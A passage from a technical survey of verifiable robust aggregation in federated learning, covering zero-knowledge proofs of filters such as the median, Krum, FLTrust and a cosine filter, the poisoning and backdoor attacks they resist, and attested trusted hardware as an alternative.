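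To prove a median without sorting inside the proof, the server can name it and prove that it is one of the submitted values, with half the others on each side. This still takes about n comparisons per parameter, one for each client. At 32 multiplications each, the 83 million comparisons add 2.7 billion multiplications, more than ten times the work of the cosine filter. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) nevertheless proposes putting a trimmed mean inside the aggregation proof, as a fallback for rounds in which the updates vary suspiciously. Unless the result of the test for suspicious variation is public, the proof would have to include the trimmed mean in every round.

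Krum looks worse, because it compares every pair of updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues call pairwise similarities impractical for this reason, and they are right about a proof that recomputes all of them. But the server only has to show that its distances are correct, and a shortcut that Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s for checking matrix products does this with far less work:

1. The server commits to the inner product of every pair of updates. The distances follow from these by addition.
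2. A source outside the server's control then publishes a random number $r_i$ for each client.
3. The server forms the combination $v = r_1u_1 + \dots + r_nu_n$. This is nearly free because the $r_i$ are public.
4. For each client i, the server proves that $u_i \cdot v$ equals $r_1(u_i\cdot u_1) + \dots + r_n(u_i \cdot u_n)$, where the right-hand side uses the inner products from step 1.

A false inner product would pass only with negligible probability, for the same reason that a wrong sum fails the random-vector check. The server now proves n long inner products instead of 1,225. By these counts, Krum should take less work to prove than the median, although it is slower to run.

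Clustering is harder to put into a circuit because the number of steps varies. FLAME, a defence against backdoors, groups updates with HDBSCAN, and RFA approaches its robust average over repeated passes through all the updates. A fixed circuit has to contain the largest number of steps anyone might need, and the server has to prove all of them every round. It could instead prove a property of the final grouping, for example that every client is closer to the centre of its own group than to the centre of the other. But this test can let the server cheat. If three clients have similarities of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the middle client can be grouped with 0, giving a centre of 0.2, or with 0.8, giving a centre of 0.6. Both groupings pass, so the server could choose whether to keep the middle client. Clustering one similarity per client, as in this example, at least means that the work in each repeated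 step doesn't depend on d.

### Reference data that only the server holds

FLTrust compares each client's update with one the server trains on its own root dataset. Given that reference update, proving that the server applied FLTrust takes about as much computation as proving the cosine filter. It is harder to prove where the reference came from.

The server could commit to the reference update, $u_0$, before the clients submit theirs, and prove that it used that one. This stops it from choosing $u_0$ to suit the updates, but $u_0$ could still be any list of numbers. The server could instead commit to the root dataset before the first round and prove every training step on it. That proof would have to cover all the arithmetic of training a neural network, usually much more than aggregation requires. The server could still commit to bad data, such as images with false labels.

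In the five-client example, the server's committed data could lead to $u_0$ = (−1.5, 1), which points in the same direction as E's poisoned update. E would then get a trust score of 1, A would get 0.12, and B, C and D would get 0. The result would be (−1.25, 1.07), and a proof that FLTrust ran correctly would still be valid. Cryptography cannot show that a dataset is representative, so somebody has to inspect it, for instance an auditor whom all the hospitals in a consortium accept.

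The server can also publish the data. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small validation dataset of low sensitivity, possibly public, and sends it to every client. A client could then inspect the examples and recompute the reference update itself. But dishonest clients would also know exactly which update direction the server rewards.

### Rules that each client proves for itself

If a filtering rule depends only on a client's own update and public values, the client can produce the proof instead of the server, showing that its update complies without revealing it. This works under secure aggregation, where the server cannot run a filter at all. It also spreads the work over the clients, each of which handles d parameters, whereas the server would handle nd.

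Norm limits were the first defences to be proved. In RoFL (2021), clients commit to their updates and prove a limit on their size. Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues (2022) object in *zPROBE* that RoFL cannot handle dropouts and that a norm limit is poorly suited to stopping attacks meant to ruin the model's accuracy. EIFFeL, from the same year, divides each update into secret shares and has the other clients help check it. According to Fan and colleagues, EIFFeL's communication grows with the square of the number of clients, while RoFL's clients have to send a commitment for every parameter. ACORN also builds its checks into secure aggregation. In the comparison by Kasyap and colleagues, none of the three lets clients verify the server's aggregation.

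zPROBE replaces the fixed limit with one that follows the data. The server puts the clients into random groups, 50 clients in seven groups in most of the experiments, and learns only the average update of each group through secure aggregation. For every parameter it takes the median of the seven averages, λ, and derives a permitted distance θ from how much the averages vary. It publishes both. Each client then proves that its own values lie within θ of λ, and the server drops clients that fail before a final secure aggregation. So the server does all the sorting in the clear, on seven numbers per parameter.

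The proofs stay small because each client proves only a few randomly chosen parameters. Checking 15 parameters catches an attacker who altered 30% of them with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁵, or 99.5%. If the attacker altered only 1%, the probability falls to 14%. For a model with 273,000 parameters, a client needed 0.46 seconds of computation per round, compared with 0.23 seconds for secure aggregation alone. Ghodsi and colleagues argue that attackers want to alter many parameters, which is reasonable for an attacker who wants to wreck the model, but a backdoor may need far fewer changes.

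Fan and colleagues have clients prove their FLTrust weight. There are two servers, and the system works only if they don't collude:

1. One server trains the reference update and sends it to the clients.
2. Each client computes its own trust score, applies it to its update, encrypts the result and attaches a proof.
3. The other server checks the proofs, discards clients whose proofs fail, and adds up the encrypted updates.
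4. The first server decrypts only the total.

Each proof is 803 bytes, whatever the size of the model, and takes about 0.4 seconds to check. For 304,000 parameters, a client took 76 seconds to encrypt its update but only 8.4 seconds to prove everything. As described, the proof also covers the encryption, but repeating public-key encryption inside a proof normally takes far more computation than the encryption itself, so the timed version may not cover it. If so, a client could prove the score of a harmless update and encrypt a poisoned one.

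Fan and colleagues say their software also supports Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. But those rules need every client's updates, and a single client has only its own. Before clients could prove these rules, the protocol would need public statistics, as zPROBE has.

*VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) avoids the second server by using a special kind of encryption. It introduces a new aggregation rule because Cai, Han and Meng found existing ones either too weak against adaptive attacks or too complex for fast proofs. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), clients first send a proof of their similarity score, and only the best-scoring clients then upload their models. Both protocols assume that the server follows the rules.

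### Who checks the clients' proofs

In all these systems a server checks the proofs, so they protect the server from dishonest clients but don't protect clients from a dishonest server. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the server that checks proofs in ByzSFL could accept an invalid one from a client it colludes with. It could also discard D's valid proof. The server in zPROBE could announce a false λ. The honest clients sent 1, 2, 1 and 2 for the first parameter, so if the server announces λ = 1 and θ = 0.5, it excludes B and D. Neither could tell that the limits were wrong, because neither has seen the group averages.

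The obvious remedy is to post the proofs on the bulletin board, where any client could check them. The finalised input set would consist of the updates with valid proofs. The server would then only have to add these updates, and clients could verify the total with a sum check. For a fixed norm limit, this is probably the simplest way to give clients a filter they can check. In zPROBE, clients would also need the group averages, with a sum check for each group, to recompute λ and θ. The groups would have to be chosen with public randomness. Posting the proofs would reveal whose proof failed, which the server could hide if it instead proved that it had applied the filter correctly.

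zPROBE's proofs cannot go on a board, because only the server can rely on them. In the proof system it uses, called Wolverine, the verifier (here the server) holds a secret number Δ. For each hidden value x, the verifier also holds a random key K, and the client holds the tag K + Δx. If Δ = 7, K = 20 and x = 3, the tag is 41. A client claiming x = 5 would need the tag 55, which it cannot work out without knowing Δ. The server knows both Δ and K and can produce a valid tag for any value, so a recorded proof could not show the other clients that D passed.

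*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) uses Wolverine for split learning, a relative of federated learning in which clients hold only the first and last layers of the model and train one after another. The limitation matters less there, because each client can run the proof with the server and the next client in parallel. With a million parameters on the client's side, the overhead was under ten seconds. If 50 clients each had to convince all the others this way, they would need 2,450 proofs per round.

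Groth16, the proof system in ByzSFL, produces proofs that anyone can check, but it requires a setup in which somebody generates the keys from secret random numbers. Whoever keeps those numbers can forge proofs. In ByzSFL the server with the decryption key runs the setup, which is acceptable as long as the proofs only protect the servers. If clients were to use the proofs to check the server, several clients would have to generate the keys together, so that forging a proof would require all of them to collude.

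### Does a public rule help attackers?

Clients can check only a rule they know, and an attacker who knows the rule can craft an update that just passes it. If the cosine filter has a public threshold of 0.5, E can send (−3, 6) instead of (−6, 4). Its similarity is then 0.52, so the filter keeps all five updates, and the average moves from the honest value of (1.5, 1.5) to (0.6, 2.4). The filter ignores length, so E can also send (−30, 60) and move the average to (−4.8, 13.2). A proof that the server ran the filter correctly would be valid in both cases.

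Keeping the threshold secret would not have helped much. Without knowing it, E could have sent (0, 60), which has a similarity of 0.81 and would have passed any threshold up to 0.8. The average would then be (1.2, 13.2). A length limit does stop E here. If the server first clips updates to a length of 3, even the aimed update (−3, 6) moves the average only to (0.93, 1.74). The limit adds little to the proof if clients already commit to their lengths.

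The experiments support this. The Fang attack exploits the server's aggregation rule. In the version aimed at Krum, the attacker looks for the largest push against the direction of training that Krum would still select. When Zhang and colleagues tested this version on ten classes of colour photographs, it cut average accuracy across the defences to 50.5%. Random noise, which requires no knowledge of the defence, cut it to 50.3%. This comparison understates what an informed attacker can do, because the attack was tuned to Krum and not to the other defences.

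*Stealth by Conformity* (2025) tests an attacker that learns from the aggregation process instead. The attacker uses this feedback to adjust how it divides its effort between poisoning and camouflage, and it raised attack success by 47% on average against nine defences. Keeping the formula secret would probably not remove such feedback, because every client has to receive the new model. An operator can still withhold the most direct feedback by proving that the filter was applied correctly without revealing its decisions on individual updates.

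### How well the provable rules work

Proving a rule is worth the cost only if the rule works. Zhang and colleagues used image classifiers for handwritten digits and colour photographs, with both evenly and unevenly distributed data. These are their averages, in per cent:

| Rule | Accuracy under poisoning, digits | Accuracy under poisoning, photographs | Backdoor success, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
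| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on photographs across the defences.

Norm clipping is the easiest of these defences to prove. It helped against attacks on accuracy but hardly reduced backdoors. The trimmed mean needs a comparison for nearly every number the clients send, and it did worse than the plain average on digits. FLTrust led in all three columns, but clients cannot judge its reference data. A version that clients can check might do worse, because attackers would know the reference update.

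The averages hide a serious weakness with uneven data, which is normal among hospitals. When clients took a single training step per round on unevenly distributed digits, FLTrust kept 88.3% accuracy under attacks meant to lower it, while the median fell to 52.3% and Krum to 45.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for such data.

Proofs also make it slower to switch to a better rule. A new rule needs a new circuit and, with Groth16, a new setup that the clients have to trust, whereas a new threshold can just be a new public input.

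## Proving that the filter and the average were both computed correctly

The cosine filter makes one decision per client instead of one per parameter, so a server can prove it with far less work than a median or a trimmed mean. Lesaignoux and colleagues published a complete protocol for the filter in September 2026. It lets anyone who can read the bulletin board check that the server filtered every submitted update by the agreed rule and averaged exactly the updates that passed.

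### Proving the average alone

Earlier proofs covered the average but not a filter. In *zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), each client sent the server its update, a Pedersen commitment to every parameter and a signature. The server added up the updates and proved that they matched the commitments, that the published total was their sum and that the signatures were valid. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, generating the proof took about 55 minutes and checking it took about half as long. Clients also had to compute their commitments, which took 10 to 20 minutes for a model half that size. With ResNet50, each client would send about 1.47 GB per round instead of 491 MB.

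The clients could have checked the same sum without any proof. Pedersen commitments can be combined into a commitment to the sum, so if the server had published the total of the clients' random openings, anyone could have checked the sum against the combined commitments. A proof is worth computing when the server has to show more than a correct sum, such as why it left an update out. zkFL also gives clients more checking work than many other schemes for checking a sum. Korneev and Ramon estimate that each client's work grows with the number of clients times the number of parameters, while in many of those schemes it grows only with the number of parameters.

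### What the clients publish

In the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, each client scales its update to a standard length. It then posts a signed commitment to each parameter of the scaled update and another to the original length. The server also receives the values and the random openings, while everyone else sees only the commitments.

The standard length is 2^λ, with λ = 23 in the timing tests. Clients round every parameter to a whole number. The five-client example uses a standard length of 1,000 to keep the numbers readable, and the scaled updates then add up to (1923, 3310).

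| | Scaled update | Original length | Inner product with the sum | Its square, in trillions | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (447, 894) | 2.236 | 3,818,721 | 14.58 | 1 |
| B | (894, 447) | 2.236 | 3,198,732 | 10.23 | 1 |
| C | (707, 707) | 1.414 | 3,699,731 | 13.69 | 1 |
| D | (707, 707) | 2.828 | 3,699,731 | 13.69 | 1 |
| E | (−832, 555) | 7.211 | 237,114 | 0.06 | 0 |

C and D have the same scaled update, but they choose different random openings, so nobody can see this from their commitments.

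### The inner products

The filter compares each scaled update with the sum of all of them. A verifier can add up the clients' commitments parameter by parameter to get commitments to the sum's two parameters, 1923 and 3310, without learning either number. The server publishes commitments to the inner product of each scaled update with the sum, the square of each inner product, and the squared length of the sum. It then has to prove that all these hidden numbers are correct.

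To do this, the server uses the fact that multiplying a Pedersen commitment by a number also multiplies the value inside it, so multiplying a commitment to 4 by 3 gives a commitment to 12. If the server multiplies D's two commitments by 1923 and 3310 and adds the results, it gets a commitment to 707 × 1923 + 707 × 3310 = 3,699,731, which is D's inner product. The server therefore only has to prove that it knows two multipliers that turn D's commitments into the published commitment to D's inner product, and that the same two numbers are inside the commitments to the sum. A small correction term accounts for the random openings. The server proves that the squares are correct in the same way, by multiplying the commitment to each inner product by the inner product itself.

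To prove that it knows a hidden number x, the server commits to a random number t, takes a random challenge e and reveals t + e·x. The verifier can check this sum against the commitments to x and t, but t keeps x hidden. A server that didn't know x could answer at most one value of e correctly. The server computes e by hashing the entire public statement, so it doesn't need to exchange messages with the verifiers and can't choose a challenge that it could answer without knowing x.

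### One hidden bit per client

Update i passes the filter if its inner product $p_i$, divided by 1,000 and by the length of the sum v, reaches the threshold TH. In the squared form, which avoids the division and the square root, the test is:

$$p_i^2 \;\ge\; \mathrm{TH}^2 \cdot 1000^2 \cdot \lVert v \rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad p_i \ge 0 .$$

In the example, the squared length of the sum is 14,654,029. With a threshold of 0.5, the right-hand side is about 3.66 trillion. The squared inner products of A to D all exceed it, and E's falls short by 3.61 trillion. An update directly opposed to D's would have an inner product of −3,699,731. Its square is the same as D's, so it would pass this comparison, but the sign condition excludes it.

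For each client, the server publishes a commitment to a bit, 1 for keep and 0 for drop. It proves that one of these statements is true:

- The bit is 1, the inner product is not negative and its square reaches the right-hand side.
- The bit is 0 and the inner product is negative.
- The bit is 0 and the square falls short.

The proof does not reveal which of the three statements is true. The server must answer one challenge per statement, and the three challenges must add up to the hash e. If the server picks a challenge before making the matching commitment, it can fabricate a convincing answer even for a false statement. It can do this for two of the three, but e then determines the remaining challenge, which the server can answer only if that statement is true. The verifier cannot tell the fabricated answers from the real one.

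### The average without the count

To drop an update, the server multiplies its length by the bit. The five products are 2236, 2236, 1414, 2828 and 0 (the lengths also carry a scale of 1,000). The server then uses these products as multipliers on the clients' commitments, as it did for the inner products, and adds the results. The calculation includes E's commitments with a multiplier of zero. The total is 5,997,570 for each parameter, or 5.998 without the scales. The exact value is 6, and the difference comes from rounding to three digits.

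Publishing the count of 4 would tell clients that the server had rejected someone, so the server proves the division too:

1. Anyone can add the five commitments to the bits and obtain a commitment to 4, without learning the number.
2. The server divides 5,997,570 by 4, rounds the result to 1,499,392 and commits to it.
3. It proves that 4 times this number differs from the total by at most half the count. The product is 5,997,568, which is 2 less than the total and therefore just close enough.
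4. It opens only the commitment to the result. Clients remove the scales and get 1.4994 for each parameter.

The server can't misstate the number of clients the filter accepted because the verifiers compute the commitment to that number themselves. The server also proves that the number is at least 1, so a round in which the filter rejects every client has no valid proof.

### Why the server cannot leave out an input

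Each verifier builds the statement from every validly signed submission on the bulletin board. If the server ignores D's update and runs the filter on the other four, its reference is (1216, 2603), and it can prove everything about that sum correctly. But the verifier adds all five sets of commitments, which together hide (1923, 3310), so the proof fails. The hash that produces the challenges also covers all the commitments, the threshold, the session and the round number, so a proof for four clients or for last week's round would use different challenges and fail.

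### What the client says about its length

The squared test assumes that every scaled update has the standard length. In the basic protocol only the server checks this, so a server that colludes with E can exploit the assumption.

Suppose E commits to (−8320, 5550), which is ten times too long, and the server overlooks this. The sum becomes (−5565, 8305), so E has largely chosen the reference that the filter uses. A's similarity is now 0.494, which just fails, C's and D's are 0.19, and B's is negative. The filter keeps only E, and the result is (−60, 40), although every step of the server's proof is valid.

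An optional extension prevents this by having each client prove that every parameter of its scaled update lies between −2^λ and 2^λ, and that the update's length is correct up to rounding. For a million parameters and λ = 23, rounding can change the length by at most 500 out of 8.4 million.

This extra proof covers the scaled update but not the original length, which the client commits to separately. Lesaignoux and colleagues state that they restrict all hidden values to publicly defined ranges. The range for the lengths has to exclude negative numbers. Otherwise E could commit to D's scaled update, (707, 707), with a length of −7.07. The filter would treat this update as well behaved and keep it, and the average would fall to (0.2, 0.2). An honest server would notice, but a colluding one could prove the result. The range should also have a low upper limit, which would restrict boosted updates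 in the same way as norm clipping and need only one comparison per client.

### Choosing the threshold

A fixed threshold is the simplest to prove, but similarities change during training, so a value that suits round 3 may not suit round 30. The variant that uses the mean of the similarities adjusts to these changes and adds about five seconds to the estimated proving time for 100 clients.

A filter that uses the mean similarity as its threshold always drops at least one client unless all the similarities are equal. When nobody is cheating, it can drop more than the half that Lesaignoux and colleagues warn about. If only A, B and C took part, the sum would point in C's direction, so C would have a similarity of 1 and A and B would each have 0.949. The mean would be 0.966, so the filter would drop A and B, two of the three honest clients.

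Another variant has several steps, each of which adds to the proof. It cubes the similarities to exaggerate the differences, then looks for a dividing line between two groups. The line starts at the mean and is repeatedly moved to the midpoint between the two groups' averages until it stops changing. In the five-client example, cubing reduces B's similarity from 0.836 to 0.583, while A, C and D stay above 0.9. The line settles at 0.61, so the filter drops B along with E. A further test decides whether there are two groups at all, so that a round without attackers can keep everyone.

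Lesaignoux and colleagues also suggest weighting each accepted update by 1/(1 − similarity), which adds about three seconds to the estimate. The weights grow very quickly as similarity approaches 1, so in the example A would get 88% of the total weight and the result would be (1.06, 1.94), almost the same as A's update alone.

### How well the filter works

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), tweets labelled by sentiment (Sentiment140) and an artificial dataset with five classes (Synthetic). They used 20 clients for Sentiment140 and 20 for Synthetic. For FEMNIST, the main text gives 30 clients but the appendix gives 50. Between 10% and 40% of the clients were malicious. They kept the threshold fixed and switched off the extensions.

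The malicious clients used six attacks. In label flipping, they train on wrong labels. In the other five, they craft the update directly. LIE, Min-max and Min-sum start from the average of the attackers' own updates and add a deviation small enough to pass for ordinary variation. STATOPT pushes against the direction of training, and in Mimic all the attackers copy the update of one unusual honest client.

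The table gives the average loss of accuracy compared with plain averaging without an attack, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Defence | All three datasets | FEMNIST | Sentiment140 | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable cosine filter | 0.0267 | 0.0188 | 0.0299 | 0.0315 |
| FLAegis | 0.0182 | 0.0115 | 0.0171 | 0.0261 |
| Median | 0.0282 | 0.039 | 0.0213 | 0.0241 |
| Krum | 0.0414 | 0.0303 | 0.0473 | 0.0467 |

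Three other detection methods lost between 0.10 and 0.22 on average, because each of them failed badly under at least one attack.

Some of the same researchers had earlier designed a method, FLAegis, without regard to proofs (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025). It converts each update into a string of symbols, compares every pair of strings, and sorts the clients into groups using the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. It then drops the smaller group and, for each parameter, picks the value where the remaining clients' values cluster most densely. Almost all of this would be impractical to prove, and giving it up lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

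The cosine filter's overall lead over the median in accuracy is 0.0015, much smaller than the standard deviations of 0.0086 for the filter and 0.0060 for the median. The lead comes entirely from FEMNIST, and the median lost less accuracy on the other two datasets. The filter is therefore about as accurate as the median and far easier to prove.

Min-sum was the hardest attack to detect on FEMNIST. The filter classified about 91% of clients correctly when 10% were malicious, and about 81% when 40% were. The filter made no errors under the other five attacks. Final accuracy barely fell under min-sum, because an update close enough to the honest ones to pass the filter cannot do much damage in a single round. STATOPT harmed the model more. With 40% malicious clients, accuracy on the tweets fell to about 0.75, while the median and Krum stayed near 0.79.

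None of the six attacks plants a backdoor, and none aims specifically at this filter's threshold. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of attack on a similar filter in *PVBRF-ID*, a system that trains a network-intrusion detector for oilfields. Their filter checks each update's length and its cosine similarity to a reference from a small clean dataset. With two attackers among ten clients, a backdoor worked on almost every triggered input, because updates that plant a backdoor are small and point the same way as honest ones. Under a trimmed mean, it worked on 5%. Attackers who knew the threshold placed their updates just inside it, so the filter never rejected them. With three such attackers, the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy across all classes, fell from 0.708 to 0.571. Clipping the accepted updates raised it to 0.641. Lesaignoux and colleagues use a different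 reference, but their filter checks only direction, so the same attacks would probably succeed against it.

### Time and storage

Lesaignoux and colleagues wrote a prototype in Python and ran it on a laptop processor. Generating and checking the proofs took minutes at the sizes they tried, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. For larger models they estimated the times from operation counts, assuming an optimised library on a rented server:

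| Clients | Parameters | Server's proof | Checking it | Each client's length proof | Checking all length proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 s | 9 s | 16 s | 17 s |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 147 s | 86 s | 156 s | 168 s |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 359 s | 84 s | 16 s | 168 s |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s | 156 s | 1,682 s |

The estimated proving times don't fit the operation counts well. Nearly every large term in the counts grows in proportion to the number of parameters, yet with 100 clients, making the model ten times larger raises the estimate by only a third, from 108 to 147 seconds. The 147-second estimate is probably more accurate, since it is roughly a tenth of the time for 1,000 clients.

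With a million parameters and 100 clients, a verifier that also checks the clients' length proofs needs about four minutes per round, or two hours over 30 rounds. With 1,000 clients, it needs 42 minutes per round. Checking the length proofs takes two thirds of this time, which the verifier could save by trusting the server on lengths.

Storage is the bigger obstacle. A commitment on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes 33 bytes, while the parameter itself takes four. With a million parameters, each client posts 33 MB, and 100 clients post 3.3 GB in every round. A verifier has to download all of it to build the statement. The server's proof would add gigabytes more, because it grows with the number of clients times the number of parameters. Hospitals that spend months collecting scans could cope with this, as Lesaignoux and colleagues argue, but phones could not.

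To reduce the load, they suggest publishing the sum of the scaled updates. Everyone could then use 1923 and 3310 directly, and each client could replace its million commitments with a single one for the whole update. The published sum would give attackers more information about the clients' data, and how much more depends on the model and the number of clients.

### The server still reads every update

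The protocol keeps updates private from the public and from other clients, but not from the server, which holds all the openings because it needs them to compute the proofs. Clients therefore cannot combine the protocol with secure aggregation, and the server can try to reconstruct private data from individual updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues leave a version with several servers to future work.

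Pedersen commitments hide their contents unconditionally, so no one else could record the bulletin board today and extract the updates later, even with a large quantum computer. An attacker could use such a computer to forge a proof, but only if they had it while the round was running.

### Hiding rejections from the rejected

The bits stay hidden even from the client that sent the update, so an attacker testing what the filter will accept cannot directly learn the result unless the server colludes with it.

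The published average still reveals some of the filter's decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, the kept updates and their average all lie within 60 degrees of the sum, so a client whose update is more than 120 degrees from the average can tell that the filter dropped it. A stricter threshold reveals more. The timing tests used 0.903, which allows about 25 degrees, so an update more than 51 degrees from the average must have been dropped.

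With that threshold, the filter would drop B and E in the five-client example and return (1.33, 1.67). E, the attacker, learns that it failed because its update is 95 degrees away from this result. B is honest, and its update is only 25 degrees away, so it can't tell whether it was dropped. Careful attackers who stay near the threshold would be just as unsure. In this example, though, the secrecy harms the honest client and doesn't stop the attacker.

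At the original threshold of 0.5, client D can tell from the proof that its update counted. The result points exactly in D's direction, which is only possible if D's update passed the filter or the server cheated, and a valid proof rules out cheating. Clients can also plant a signal in their updates and look for it in the returned model, as Qin and colleagues propose, so a determined client can find out whether it was selected even when the selection is hidden.

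Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) warn in *Fairness in Federated Learning* that clients wrongly taken for attackers may lose their reputation, places in later projects and payments for participating. Hidden selection protects a rejected client's reputation with the other members, but the server's operator still knows about the rejection. The client also keeps paying for training runs that may have no effect on the model.

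Clients with unusual data bear most of this risk. When Aljumaily and colleagues ran Multi-Krum without any attackers, it accepted 40.7% of updates from the third of clients whose data differed most from a reference sample, and 93.5% from the third whose data differed least. Their own filter had a similar bias when they set a tight limit on update length, accepting 33.7% and 82.4%. With a looser limit, it accepted over 99% from both groups. An operator who saw such figures could correct the limit, as they did, but if selection were hidden, clients would not have the figures they needed to complain.

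PVBRF-ID, by contrast, publishes every accept or reject decision, so clients can confirm that each accepted update entered the sum. But the decisions also reveal something about the clients' data, since the clients with the most unusual data had the fewest updates accepted under the tight limit. The system also doesn't prove that the decisions are correct. It uses two servers, and Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that a server that deviates from the protocol during the test could change a decision without failing the audit. They exclude this case by assuming that the servers follow the protocol.

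The protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues would allow a compromise. The commitments to the bits stay on the board, and the server can open any one of them, but only to its true value. A consortium could require the server to send each member the openings for its own bits after the last round, when attackers can no longer use them to adjust their updates in that training run. The proofs would already have shown that the server applied the rule correctly, so members could appeal only against the rule itself. A hospital that discovers the filter dropped its update in 25 of 30 rounds could show the openings to the other members and argue for a lower threshold next time.

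## Running the server's code in attested hardware

The zero-knowledge proofs above take a server minutes per round and work only for filters that suit a proof. A server can avoid both limits by running ordinary code in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory stays encrypted and inaccessible even to the machine's administrator. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running there. Clients then rely on the processor's maker instead of a mathematical proof.

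### From the chip's signature to the client's upload

Suppose the five clients have agreed on the cosine filter with a threshold of 0.5. Following the attestation scheme that Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe in *Confidential Federated Computations*, simplified here to a single program, a round would go as follows:

1. The server loads the software into the protected area. The chip computes a hash of the first piece to start, the firmware. The firmware hashes the operating system before starting it, and so on up to the aggregation program. If the operator changes the threshold in the code from 0.5 to 0.9, the last hash changes.
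2. The program generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside.
3. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the program's public key. A chain of certificates links the chip's signing key to its maker.
4. Client D checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects.
5. If they match, D encrypts its update, (2, 2), with the public key and sends it. The operator can store and forward the encrypted update but not read it.
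6. The program decrypts the five updates, runs the filter, and returns (1.5, 1.5) with its own signature.

The report has to include the public key. Otherwise the server could show D a genuine report alongside its own key and read everything D sent.

The hashes cover only what the server loaded before the measurement. If the program reads its threshold from a settings file afterwards, D must check the settings too. In Meta's system, described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), clients compare the hash of the running program with the one published alongside its source code. They also check the program's starting parameters and that the key exchange came from inside the protected area.

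### Where the expected hash comes from

A matching hash is useful to D only if somebody knows what the program does. The operator therefore publishes the source code and makes the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file and hash. Without a reproducible build, an auditor could read harmless source code and still not know whether the running program came from it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the audits of Nitro, Amazon's version of this technology, which give no technical guarantee that the designs the auditors saw match the ones in production.

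A phone can't compile the server's code to compute its hash, so it needs a list of acceptable hashes. In the simplest version of Google's system, the phone received this list and recorded the programs it accepted in its own log. A researcher might have had to inspect every phone to find all the programs that phones had accepted.

In the newer version, Google signs the hash of each approved program and publishes the signature in Rekor, a public log run by an independent non-profit. Anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry. The phone refuses to upload without an inclusion proof, which is the log's signed confirmation that the entry exists. Outsiders can watch Rekor for entries signed with Google's key and so find every program that a phone could accept, but they have to trust the log's operator not to sign false confirmations.

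Google approves its own programs. Eichner and colleagues explain that phones could also require a signature from an independent auditor, but Google's production system did not require one. The log therefore prevents Google from using a secret program but not a harmful one. Phones would accept a signed and logged program that leaked data until somebody read the code and reported the problem. A hospital consortium could be stricter with little extra work, since each member could build the program itself and sign the hash, and members' software could require all the signatures.

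On a phone, the operator also supplies the software that does the checking. Google publishes the source of this client code, but Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that it has to be built into apps that may be proprietary or that outsiders cannot rebuild. A phone user has to trust the app to perform the check, whereas a hospital can run its own verifier.

### Any defence, at close to normal speed

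The program inside the protected area works on unencrypted updates, so it can sort, compare and cluster them. It can even run FLAME's clustering, which is awkward to prove, by calling a library. The program can also use data that clients never see. With FLTrust, for example, the published code could contain a hash of the root dataset and run only on data that matches it, although somebody would still have to inspect that dataset.

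*Voltran* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) ran aggregation in Intel's SGX, which protects part of a single program. This was almost 200 times as fast as a scheme based on secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute on data that none of them can read. *Voltran* also ran existing aggregation schemes inside SGX without any loss in performance.

SGX's main limit is memory. Most versions reserve 128 or 256 MB, and beyond that the processor has to encrypt data and move it out, which is slow. Fifty updates for the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters take 333 MB. Voltran divides the clients among several SGX machines, each of which computes part of the average. This wouldn't work for Krum or the median, which compare clients with each other. Those rules could be split by parameter instead, because squared distances add up across parameters. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's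 TDX, which Google's systems build on, protect whole virtual machines, so they can use much more memory.

In preliminary measurements by Eichner and colleagues, protection slowed computation much less than it slowed moving data, since the machine must copy every input into protected memory and decrypt it. Aggregation is one of the tasks slowed more, because it moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic. Training is slowed less, but support for protected computation on graphics processors was still very limited when they wrote. Daly and colleagues have trained models of up to 10 million parameters in protected hardware, on as few as 14 machines, and expect to need graphics processors for much larger models.

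Any code inside the protected area could contain a bug that attestation would not detect, because attestation only verifies which program is running. Google therefore keeps scheduling and storage outside that area. It can also choose between a minimal operating system that auditors can read more easily and a full Linux system that runs faster and supports more software.

### Google's keyboard and Recorder app

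In 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* described outside verification of the keyboard's privacy claims as a future possibility. The first deployment of such verification came two years later. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) explain how Gboard learns new words that many people type without learning anyone's private ones. The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, while the earlier method took weeks.

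The system also gives stronger differential privacy, which means that one device's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. Against a server that looked at the uploads, the old method had ε = 10 per device per day, a factor of about 22,000. The new method has ε = ln 3 per device per week, a factor of 3. It can add much less noise because it adds the noise to the total, inside a program that outsiders can inspect.

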